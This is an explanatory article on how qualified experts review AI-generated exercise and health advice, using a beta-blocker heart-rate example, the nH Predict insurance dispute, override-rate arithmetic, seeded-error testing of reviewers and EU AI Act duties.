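# Human expert oversight of AI advice on exercise and health

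## Who is the expert, and where does AI advice reach them?

Human expert oversight of AI advice on exercise and health means that a qualified person checks, corrects or stops what an AI system recommends. The system may write a training plan, change a rehabilitation exercise or answer a question about a sore knee. The expert is the coach, trainer, exercise physiologist (a specialist in how the body responds to exertion), physiotherapist or doctor who is responsible for the advice. Some experts read every plan before it goes out, while others look at a dashboard once a day. Many people who follow AI advice have no expert overseeing it.

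More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors* reports that almost three in ten Britons use chatbots for health advice. Neither figure separates exercise from other health topics. Most research on oversight concerns doctors, radiologists and pilots, and very little concerns coaches.

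### Exercise prescription

An exercise prescription is an individual plan that sets the frequency, intensity, time, type, volume and progression of exercise, which professionals shorten to FITT-VP. For example, a 60-year-old man might be prescribed brisk walking (type) four times a week (frequency) for 30 minutes each time (time) at a heart rate of 112 to 128 beats a minute (intensity), with five minutes added to each walk every fortnight (progression). Volume is the total amount of exercise, which here starts at 120 minutes a week. A plan can be sensible in five of these respects and harmful in the sixth. Intensity is especially hard to judge on paper because the same heart rate can mean an easy walk for one person and exhaustion for another.

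Not all advice about exercise needs an expert's attention. A reminder to take the stairs carries little risk for most people. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions that make AI guidance a safety matter: the guidance sets an individual dose or rate of progression; it bears on something like pain, heart risk, injury, frailty or chronic disease; and the person is likely to act on it before any professional has looked at it again. The article is a narrative review of 37 sources, and the conditions are the reviewers' own interpretation. Nobody has yet shown that services that use these conditions have fewer injuries, but they are still a good rule of thumb. The walking plan above would meet all three if the man had a heart condition and found the plan on his phone.

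Exercise advice differs from most other medical advice because people are likely to act on it immediately. A drug recommendation normally passes through a doctor who prescribes it and a pharmacist who dispenses it, and an AI reading of a scan normally goes to a radiologist, but a workout needs no intermediary. Pan and colleagues note that users may act on personalised exercise advice within minutes, and they often do so at home or on a road, where nobody is present to notice that they have gone pale. For older adults, people with chronic disease and patients in rehabilitation, even a small error in dose or progression can matter clinically.

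One built-in safeguard in exercise is that people can stop when something hurts, but they have to recognise the pain as a warning and take it seriously. This is difficult in rehabilitation, where some discomfort may be normal and patients cannot always tell it from a sign of harm.

### Three settings

Most people get AI exercise advice as consumers. Google Health Coach, for example, runs on Google's Gemini language model and works with Fitbit trackers and Pixel Watches. Google scheduled its release for 19 to 26 May 2026, at $9.99 a month or $99 a year. Subscribers get a weekly plan with personal targets and tailored workouts. They can ask the coach to change the plan, or adjust the repetitions, sets, weights and duration themselves.

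Google leaves users to check the coach's advice. It describes the coach's output as information, not medical advice, and warns people in pain not to rely on the coach to decide whether an exercise is safe. It also recommends that people with cardiovascular, metabolic or kidney disease see a doctor before they start. That is sound advice, but it involves the doctor only at the beginning. A doctor may give a heart patient general permission to exercise in week one and never see the much harder workout the coach suggests in week six.

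OpenAI launched a competing service, Health in ChatGPT, for adults in the United States on 23 July 2026, on the web and on iPhones. By late November it had added Android phones and the desktop application, as Infobae reported in *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026). Users can connect medical records from supported US hospital systems, as well as wearable data through Apple Health or Android's Health Connect. They can then ask how their sleep relates to their workouts or what has changed since their last appointment. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the service as a support for medical care, not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet one of OpenAI's launch illustrations shows ChatGPT recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner, based on the user's recent activity and a missed workout. This recommendation is a small exercise prescription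 because it specifies a time, a type and an intensity.

In professional sport, AI advice usually goes to staff before it reaches the athlete. Dergaa, Barbaria and colleagues (2026) describe the typical system in *Toward autonomous artificial intelligence agents in sports science*. Athletes train with sensors on, someone uploads the data, and algorithms turn them into fatigue scores, injury-risk predictions or recovery recommendations on a dashboard. A sports scientist then logs in, interprets the figures for each athlete, decides what to do, tells the people concerned through some other channel and oversees the change on the field. A team might monitor 25 to 30 athletes a day, with separate systems for load, sleep, nutrition and injury risk. The reviewers estimate that 12 to 24 hours can pass between a worrying pattern and a change in training.

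*Wearable Biosensing and Machine Learning for Data-Driven Training and Coaching Support* (Madrigal-Cerezo, Domínguez-Sanz and Martín-Rodríguez, 2026), a review of 188 publications, concludes that the evidence supports using wearable and machine-learning systems in sport as aids to decisions, not as autonomous coaches. One recurring weakness was overconfident prediction when the model had no contextual or psychosocial information. An athlete kept awake by a new baby and one kept awake by an infection may produce similar data, but a coach can tell the difference by talking to both of them.

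In rehabilitation and clinical care, the expert is a professional with a duty to a particular patient. In remote rehabilitation, for instance, software can draft the next stage of an exercise programme and a physiotherapist can confirm it before the patient begins. Pan and colleagues suggest that services decide in advance which recommendations can go out with standard safeguards, which need confirmation from a clinician or exercise professional, and which should trigger a referral. The physiotherapist would then not see every recommendation, so effective oversight would depend heavily on whether the service had sorted them correctly.

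Users of Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company, discuss a health concern on its platform and reach a licensed doctor when necessary, according to ChannelNews's *Oura Expands Beyond Smart Rings With US$625 Million AI Doctor Deal* (2026). The service includes prescriptions, reviews of laboratory results and support for chronic disease. Oura, which makes a ring that tracks sleep, heart rate and activity, announced on 10 November 2026 that it would buy the company and combine the ring's data with Counsel's medical platform. If the plan succeeds, it will be harder to distinguish a consumer gadget from a clinic. *AI is coming for primary care* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that experts expect AI either to let primary care doctors manage more patients or to replace them. Even if doctors are not replaced, one with twice as many patients and the same working day would have half as long for each,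 which leaves less time for oversight.

### Approving, monitoring or absent

The setting alone does not determine how much control an expert has. It helps to ask what happens if the expert does nothing.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, so nobody uses the plan until the physiotherapist releases it. The sports dashboards work in much the same way, since staff must act on a fatigue score before it changes anyone's training. Whether the approval is a real check or only a signature depends on the reviewer's knowledge, time, authority and practical means to change the result.

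An expert who monitors has a different job, because the advice takes effect unless the expert steps in. In a hypothetical example from Dergaa and colleagues, an athlete's heart rate fails to rise as expected during a hard interval session. An AI agent, which is software that acts without waiting for a request, immediately lowers the intensity of the remaining intervals, notifies the supervising coach and schedules a wellness check for the next morning. The coach can reverse the change only after it has happened, but the correction might otherwise wait until the next day. As of April 2026, Dergaa and colleagues had found no peer-reviewed research on fully autonomous agents of this kind in sport, so the benefit of this speed remains hypothetical.

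When no expert is present, only the user can object to the advice. Dergaa and colleagues maintain that qualified practitioners must keep final authority in every scenario, but they also accept that an unsupervised system might help someone with type 2 diabetes who has no access to a clinical exercise physiologist. These views are hard to reconcile, because a person with no practitioner cannot defer to one. The second view seems more realistic, since many users of a $9.99 subscription would otherwise get no advice, although the reviewers themselves call the health benefit speculative.

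### The beta-blocker example

The man with the walking plan can show what an expert might add. He is 60, he has heart disease, and his app holds his age and the readings from his watch. It holds no record of his beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart by blocking the effect of adrenaline on it. The app estimates his maximum heart rate with a common formula:

Maximum heart rate = 220 − age = 220 − 60 = 160 beats a minute

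It then sets the intensity at 70–80% of that maximum:

0.70 × 160 = 112 and 0.80 × 160 = 128 beats a minute

For a healthy 60-year-old this is a reasonable but rough first guess, because people of the same age can differ in their true maximum by ten beats or more. For this patient the starting figure is probably much too high. A beta-blocker lowers the heart rate at rest and during exertion, including the highest rate he can reach, by an amount that depends on the drug, the dose and the person. If, for illustration, his maximum on the drug is 130, the target runs from 86% to 98% of it, so an app that was meant to prescribe a brisk walk has prescribed exercise close to his limit. The same percentages of 130 would have given a zone of 91 to 104.

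The watch may not reveal the mistake. It may show 105 beats a minute when he is already struggling, and an app that only compares the reading with the target would prompt him to walk faster. The hypothetical agent from the sports example would treat a low heart rate as a possible sign of fatigue or illness and reduce the effort, which would be safer for him but would still miss the cause.

An expert can find the cause by asking what medicines he takes. She can then set the intensity based on his own response to exercise rather than his age. She can use perceived exertion, where he rates how hard the work feels on a numbered scale, or refer him for a supervised exercise test, taken on his usual medication, which measures the heart rate he reaches and shows whether symptoms appear.

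Software could avoid this error too, if it had the right information. Users of Health in ChatGPT can connect their records or enter their medication themselves, but they can also ask questions without connecting anything, and OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* points out that a chatbot cannot recover what a watch never recorded. Lee Schwamm, a doctor at Yale quoted by The Week, says AI has no way to draw out what a patient leaves unsaid. This is too strong as a general claim, because a chatbot can ask about medication, and OpenAI says its newer models are better at asking for missing context. When information is missing, the patient's safety depends on whether the chatbot asks for it every time it should.

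### How a review can go wrong

Suppose the same plan goes to a physiotherapist for approval. The referral letter in front of her mentions the beta-blocker, but she approves 112 to 128 because the software calculated it. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system did not flag. Her approval is also overreliance, which means accepting advice that is wrong.

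Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. The physiotherapist would do this if she distrusted the formula so much that she rejected the same zone for a healthy 60-year-old whom it suited. Rejecting or changing a recommendation counts as an override whether or not the recommendation was right, so a high number of overrides is little evidence of how well she reviews advice unless someone also knows which recommendations were wrong.

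Deskilling is the loss of a professional skill through lack of use. A physiotherapist who has spent years approving heart-rate zones calculated by software might find, when the software is down, that she can no longer set exercise intensity from a patient's breathing, face and answers to her questions.

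## What makes an expert's review more than a signature?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The physiotherapist who approved a target heart rate of 112 to 128 beats a minute for a man on a beta-blocker followed this recommendation, but her approval made him no safer than if the app had sent the plan straight to his phone.

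Her approval is an example of nominal oversight, which is approval by a person who cannot, or in practice does not, change the outcome. Meaningful oversight can look identical in a patient's file, but the reviewer has the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to detect and correct bad advice.

### Knowledge, time, authority and the means to act

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed four conditions for meaningful oversight in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, says clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. The commentary is about medical AI in general and offers an argument rather than trial results, so it doesn't show how many injuries these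 conditions would prevent in a physiotherapy clinic. But they apply easily to physiotherapy, because none of them is specific to doctors.

An expert reviewer needs to understand the system as well as the medicine. The physiotherapist may know what a beta-blocker does to the heart and still approve the plan because she assumes the app has allowed for the drug. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, an article on human control of AI in medical care, a clinician should know which values decision-support software estimates, what it assumes, and whether its output describes a population or the individual patient. In this case, the physiotherapist should know that the app estimates the man's maximum heart rate from his age alone, using a formula that describes an average person.

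*The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* argues that this asks too much, because the demand for oversight pushes doctors into endless digital training although they are not software specialists and some will never be able to rebut the AI. This is a fair complaint about complicated systems, but the physiotherapist does not need to read code. A note under the heart-rate zone, such as "estimated from age, medication not considered", would probably be enough. But if another AI tool had summarised the referral letter and left out the drug, she would have no reason to suspect anything.

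The physiotherapist needs time because the error is not visible in the plan itself. To catch it, she has to open the referral letter, find the beta-blocker in a list of medicines, remember that the app ignores it and work out a safer zone. If she has about a minute, she will probably skip the letter. The legal scholar Nicholson Price makes a similar point about clinicians in general, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He expects clinicians to become more familiar with AI as medical schools teach it, but he expects automation bias to persist in high-pressure situations. He also warns that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. The physiotherapist may therefore learn what she needs from a training course but still have too little time to use it.

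Next, suppose she has time and spots the mistake, but the clinic lets only a cardiologist change heart-rate targets. She writes a note to the cardiologist, who doesn't read it until Thursday, two days after the man's walk. She can also lack authority in practice when the rules appear to grant it. If her manager asks her to justify every change but never an approval, she will soon learn that approving is less trouble.

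Finally, she may have full authority but no way to use it. The plan may have reached the man's watch before it reached her, or her screen may offer only "approve" and "reject", with rejected plans going back to the same software, which calculates 112 to 128 again from the same age. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* rightly states that clinicians must be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision. With exercise, reversal is often impossible. A heart patient cannot undo a hill climb at 128 beats a minute, so the power to suspend a plan before he starts is worth much more than the power to correct it afterwards.

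Meeting one condition well does not make up for missing another. A physiotherapist with an hour to review each plan still can't correct it if the software doesn't let her edit it. Most of the conditions are also outside her control, because someone else chose the software, wrote the clinic's rules and decided how many plans she reviews. This is why van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for oversight at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, rather than rely on individual vigilance.

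### Intentions and responsibility

A physiotherapist who is equipped to review a plan properly could still approve it because it is the end of the day and she wants to go home. Sarah Sterz and colleagues allow for this in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), where they argue that an effective overseer of AI in any field has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

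Causal power is the ability to affect the system and its consequences, which takes both authority and the practical means to intervene. Epistemic access is access to the relevant facts about both the patient and the software. A physiotherapist who understood the app perfectly but never received the referral letter would lack it. Self-control is the ability to decide what to do and then do it, which exhaustion can weaken. Fitting intentions are the right aims for the job. The physiotherapist should review plans to protect patients, but a clinic that pays her for each plan she approves gives her a reason to clear the queue instead.

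This account does not list time separately, although a lack of it would damage both epistemic access and self-control. Van de Sande and colleagues include time but not intentions. A clinic would do well to check both lists, because it can easily measure the minutes spent on each plan but forget to ask what its payment scheme encourages.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven consider machines such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, where people may have no chance to approve each action. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises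 their own responsibility for the outcome.

The walking app fails the tracking condition before the physiotherapist opens the plan, because it produces the same heart-rate zone whether or not the man takes the drug. The clinic wants him to exercise at a moderate effort, and the drug changes which heart rates are moderate for him. Tracing might lead to the physiotherapist, or to the product manager who left medication off the sign-up form. If neither understood what the omission would do, the app fails the tracing condition too.

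The accounts disagree about an app that has no reviewer but always asks about beta-blockers, and refuses to set a heart-rate zone for anyone who takes one. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, people might have meaningful control over this app, because it responds to the right fact and its designers know why. For van de Sande and colleagues, no clinician is in a position to exercise judgement. The app is probably better than a hurried physiotherapist at preventing this one error, because it asks every time. The physiotherapist is more useful for problems that no designer anticipated, such as when a patient mentions in passing that he nearly fainted.

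### Is expert review mostly reassurance?

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues take a much harsher view in The Lancet in June 2026. They argue that human-in-the-loop review works more as symbolic reassurance than as real protection. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces their summary and some extracts.

They argue, in part, that clinicians work under constraints that stop them from questioning the software properly. They add that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries have so many patients that constant human review is unrealistic and may even increase the risk. This part of the criticism would not apply to a clinic that met the four conditions.

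Their other arguments are harder to answer, because they would apply even to a physiotherapist with unlimited time. AI can spread an existing inequity to very many patients, and a single reviewer may miss harm that falls on people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as age and sex. Suppose an app moves older women through a knee programme more slowly than men with the same test results. Each woman's plan looks cautious, so a careful physiotherapist would approve it. She would see the pattern only if she compared hundreds of plans, which is not her job.

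The term "humanwashing", modelled on greenwashing, is used to accuse companies of advertising a human reviewer to make an automated process look supervised. This can happen without anyone lying. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the governance of clinical AI, warns that a nominal checkpoint may satisfy procedure while the algorithm keeps almost as much influence as before. *Beyond Automation* similarly observes that in medical organisations, the machine may still lead a process that formally has a human in the loop when clinicians lack time, authority, training and information.

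The best reply to Abulibdeh and colleagues is that they have described bad review, and services can fix much of what is wrong with it. Their own proposals keep people involved, since they want clinicians to treat AI as one voice in a discussion, communities to be able to suspend harmful systems, and organisations to carry more of the liability. Van de Sande and colleagues also think individual vigilance is not enough, so the two teams agree more than their language suggests. To detect harm to groups, a service can compare results by age, sex and other characteristics while experts continue to review individual plans. The comparison might reveal the older women's slow progress but would probably miss one man's beta-blocker, which a physiotherapist with his letter could find.

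A company can go a long way towards answering the charge of humanwashing by showing how many unsafe plans its reviewers catch, but not by showing only that a professional approved every plan.

Both replies assume services will pay for careful review, and some will not. If proper review costs more than the software saves, a service has a financial reason to keep the expert's signature but cut the time the expert spends reviewing. The Lancet criticism is right about any service that does this.

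### nH Predict and the 1% target

A dispute over payment for rehabilitation in the United States shows how an organisation can keep experts involved in decisions while discouraging them from disagreeing with an algorithm. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides rehabilitation after a hospital stay. NaviHealth used it to manage these stays for Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

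Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023), of the health news site STAT, investigated NaviHealth using internal documents and interviews with former employees. They describe how a case manager enters a patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software compares the patient with a database of six million others and predicts how long the patient will stay, such as 17 days. In principle, two qualified people review that prediction: the case manager, who can press for more days or recommend that payment stop, and a NaviHealth doctor, who makes the final decision.

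In practice, the prediction could strongly influence the reviewer's decision. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth, the algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that figure in concluding that Walter had recovered enough, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

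Former employees told STAT that they had less freedom to disagree after UnitedHealth took over. Internal documents set a 2022 target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. The company tightened this to less than 1% for 2023. NaviHealth calculated the figure across a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for 101. If one of them needed ten extra days, the others would have to leave a combined nine days early to keep the case manager on target. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

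Case managers also had a script for nursing homes that objected. If a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, they were to answer, in part, that the prediction already accounted for severity, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The question is reasonable if the person asking wants to know the answer. The man on the beta-blocker, for example, would be different because he takes a drug the software has no information about.

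Staff also had little time. One case manager had 27 patients, and had recently had 40. In 2021, staff complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations for longer care, and a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If so, a doctor who did not know the patients was overruling the staff who did. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study that used the discharge of newborn babies as its test case, similarly found that staff who recognised or reported a concern did not necessarily control the final decision.

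UnitedHealth rejects the former employees' account. It told STAT that it neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards staff for denying it, and that medical directors make adverse coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that supervisors judged employees on several measures, not on the 1% target alone. The former employees may have reasons to be critical. Most of them spoke anonymously, and Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who gave her name, said NaviHealth fired her for missing both performance goals and paperwork deadlines. Several others thought the algorithm itself was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

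The written target is the strongest evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory. Even if managers also considered other things, the target gave case managers a reason unrelated to the patient to agree with the software. The case concerns payment for care, not exercise prescription, but the former case managers in STAT's last report were all licensed therapists. A clinic that scored its physiotherapists on how closely they followed an app would put them under similar pressure.

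### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used a faulty algorithm to deny coverage. In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal law blocked most of their claims but allowed two contract claims to continue, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). UnitedHealth had stated in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs say the company used the algorithm instead, while the company says its medical directors decided. The case may therefore depend on how much a doctor has to do before a decision counts as the doctor's own.

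The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, may help to settle this. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a Senate report of October 2024, which found that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began to use NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it does not show on its own that the additional denials were wrong or that the algorithm caused them.

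The judge left open whether anyone used nH Predict to decide coverage. She accepted the company's evidence that NaviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, so the dispute concerns skilled nursing facilities. NaviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's.

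Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action on behalf of other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, a rule that can stop customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) objects that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. The court had not by then decided whether the algorithm or the doctors had ended the patients' cover.

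### Why approval records prove little

The plaintiffs' complaint in the lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of appeals against these denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* identifies the complaint as the source of the 90% error rate that posts about the lawsuit often attribute to nH Predict. At the alleged rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the 9,980 unappealed denials were wrong.

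The patients who appeal may also have unusually strong cases. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches the late stages so that nobody exhausts the appeals process, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). If that is true, some reversals reflect the company's legal strategy more than the patient's need for care.

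A clinic's override rate, the share of AI recommendations that its experts override, has a similar weakness. The following figures are invented. Software at a clinic writes 200 exercise plans a week, of which 10 are unsafe, and a physiotherapist has four hours to review them:

4 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 200 plans = 72 seconds a plan

Each week, Reviewer A catches 8 of the 10 unsafe plans and needlessly changes 2 sound ones. Reviewer B changes 10 plans at random without reading any. Since one plan in 20 is unsafe, B fixes an average of one unsafe plan every two weeks, even on the generous assumption that any change to an unsafe plan makes it safe.

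| Average week | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans changed, out of 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Sound plans changed, out of 190 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Unsafe plans that reach patients | 2 | 9.5 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell these reviewers apart, although nearly five times as many unsafe plans get past B. The reason is that the override rate adds together two different things:

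Override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the share of plans that are unsafe, d is the share of unsafe plans that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of sound plans that the reviewer changes. For reviewer A, d is 0.80 and f is 2 ÷ 190, or about 0.0105:

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.0105 = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05

For reviewer B, who picks at random, d and f are both 0.05:

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05

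Even a manager who knew that 5% of the AI's plans were unsafe couldn't tell from the override rate whether a reviewer had changed the right ones. If 10 of 200 plans were unsafe, a reviewer who changed only those 10 would have an override rate of 5%, and so would a reviewer who changed 10 sound plans and released every unsafe one.

Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a software update cuts the number of unsafe plans from 10 a week to 2, and reviewer A works as well as before. Her override rate falls from 5% to about 1.8%, and a manager might conclude that she has stopped paying attention. If the manager then asked for more overrides, reviewer A could add them only by changing more of the sound plans or by catching the few unsafe ones she still misses, and changing sound plans is much easier.

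More detailed paperwork would not solve the problem, because reviewer B could meet every requirement in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*. The paper's sensible requirements are that institutions specify who reviews AI-mediated decisions, when they do it, what information and override authority they have, and how they document the review.

Records can show that a review was bad more easily than that it was good. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a separate lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A log showing that speed would make it clear that the doctors had not considered each patient. But a log of 72 seconds for every plan would not show whether the physiotherapist had spent that time reading the referral letter.

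### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

To measure d, someone has to know which plans are unsafe before the reviewer sees them. A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real AI outputs to test whether reviewers catch it. The clinic could write a plan for an invented patient on a beta-blocker, with a heart-rate zone calculated from age alone, and put it in the physiotherapist's queue with a referral letter that mentions the drug. If she catches 16 of 20 such plans, the estimate of d is 80%. Airport security similarly uses software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them.

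The clinic also needs to measure f, because a reviewer who changed every plan would catch every seeded error. To measure it, the clinic can include plans that several independent experts have already judged sound and count how many she changes.

Having a second expert recheck a sample of approved plans is simpler than seeding errors, but it is a slow way to find a bad reviewer. Reviewer A approves 190 plans a week, 2 of them unsafe. A random check of 20 would miss both about 80% of the time. The same check on reviewer B would find nothing wrong in roughly one week out of three. Seeded errors give more information for the same effort because each one tests whether the reviewer can detect a problem.

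They can also help show why a review fails. If the physiotherapist catches most of the errors when she has five minutes for each plan but misses most of them when she has 72 seconds, she needs more time rather than more training. If she notices the errors but the wrong heart-rate zone stays in the final plan, the problem is her authority or the software. The clinic should therefore record what she noticed separately from what the patient would have received.

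*From model failure to system harm*, an article on the safety of healthcare AI, recommends that organisations test how people respond to incorrect advice and to deliberately withheld recommendations. For example, if an app normally warns a physiotherapist about patients with heart disease, the clinic could remove the warning from a test case and see whether she still checks the patient's medication. Researchers have tested doctors with both kinds of error in controlled experiments, but a clinic's own test has the advantage of using its staff, software and workload.

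A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a physiotherapist catches 16 of 20 errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92% (95% confidence interval, Wilson method). If 10 real plans a week are unsafe, the physiotherapist might be missing about one of them or about four. Catching 80 of 100 errors would narrow the range to about 71% to 87%. But a clinic that seeded four errors a week would need 25 weeks to collect 100 results, and the software might change in the meantime.

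Seeding more errors each week would be faster, but reviewers might learn to expect them. With 10 real unsafe plans in the queue and 10 seeded ones, the physiotherapist would see unsafe plans about twice as often as usual. She might become more alert than in an ordinary week, which would inflate the estimate of d. She might also learn to recognise the tests, for instance because invented patients have tidier referral letters than real ones. Varying the errors and drawing the details from real cases would help. Staff should still know that the clinic runs such tests, because otherwise the first one they discover may feel like a trap.

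The clinic must also ensure that a seeded plan cannot reach a patient if the reviewer misses it. An invented patient is therefore the safest choice. If the clinic alters a real patient's plan instead, its software must block the altered version even after the physiotherapist approves it.

A clinic can seed only the mistakes it has thought of, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. The estimate of 80% applies to errors like those in the test, and the physiotherapist may do much worse with a problem that nobody at the clinic has seen before. If the test's designer does not know that beta-blockers lower the heart rate, the test will not include an error involving them.

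## What do laws and professional rules require of the reviewer?

The EU AI Act comes closer than most laws to describing a competent reviewer, although it does not require clinics to test reviewers with seeded errors. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a clinic buys rehabilitation software from the company that developed it, the company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. A physiotherapist the clinic employs to review the software's plans is neither, so the two organisations have the legal duties.

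Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a reviewer can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, here the clinic. The clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

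Together, the two articles cover most of what van de Sande and colleagues ask for, but neither mentions time. A regulator might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the referral letter, but until then, a clinic that allows reviewers 72 seconds per plan breaks no explicit limit.

### A duty to know about automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers to help reviewers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this requirement as a duty to display a notice. The physiotherapist would then see a warning not to trust the software too much but would still have 72 seconds for the review.

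Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The duty to raise awareness of automation bias falls expressly on the software company, but the clinic controls many of the causes, such as tiredness and a heavy workload. They would extend the duty to deployers such as the clinic by reading Articles 14 and 26 together. This interpretation is sensible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. There is also a risk of overcorrection, because a software company that wanted to protect itself could attach doubts to every plan, and reviewers might start to reject good ones.

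Enforcement would be difficult because one bad approval rarely proves automation bias. The physiotherapist might have made the same mistake without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers knew about the bias and how quickly they approved each case. A clinic's records of how often its reviewers caught deliberately planted errors would be better evidence.

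### When exercise software is high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and exercise software usually becomes high-risk through medical-device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI system qualifies if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the device rules also require an outside body to assess it.

Whether software is a medical device depends almost entirely on what its maker claims it does, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a summary of EU guidance. CiteMed's *Guidance on the Classification of Medical Device Software (MDSW) for EU MDR* explains that Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Devices in those classes need outside assessment. Makers can certify some class I devices themselves, and the high-risk rules may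 not apply to these devices.

If a company sells the walking app "to help you stay active", the app is a lifestyle product and the law does not require anyone to review its plans. If the company sells the same app for rehabilitation after a heart attack, it is probably a medical device in class IIa or above. Either way, the app gives a man on a beta-blocker the same unsafe heart-rate zone. A small disclaimer may not exempt the app from device law, because regulators also look at the maker's advertising and instructions. But a company that avoids medical claims can reach many heart patients without becoming a medical-device maker. The conditions that Pan and colleagues propose would apply to this app, because they depend on the advice and the person who follows it.

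A high-risk app may still have no reviewer. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, so a man who follows a rehabilitation app at home does not have to appoint anyone to check its advice. Unless a clinic or another organisation runs the service, he depends on whatever safeguards the provider has built in.

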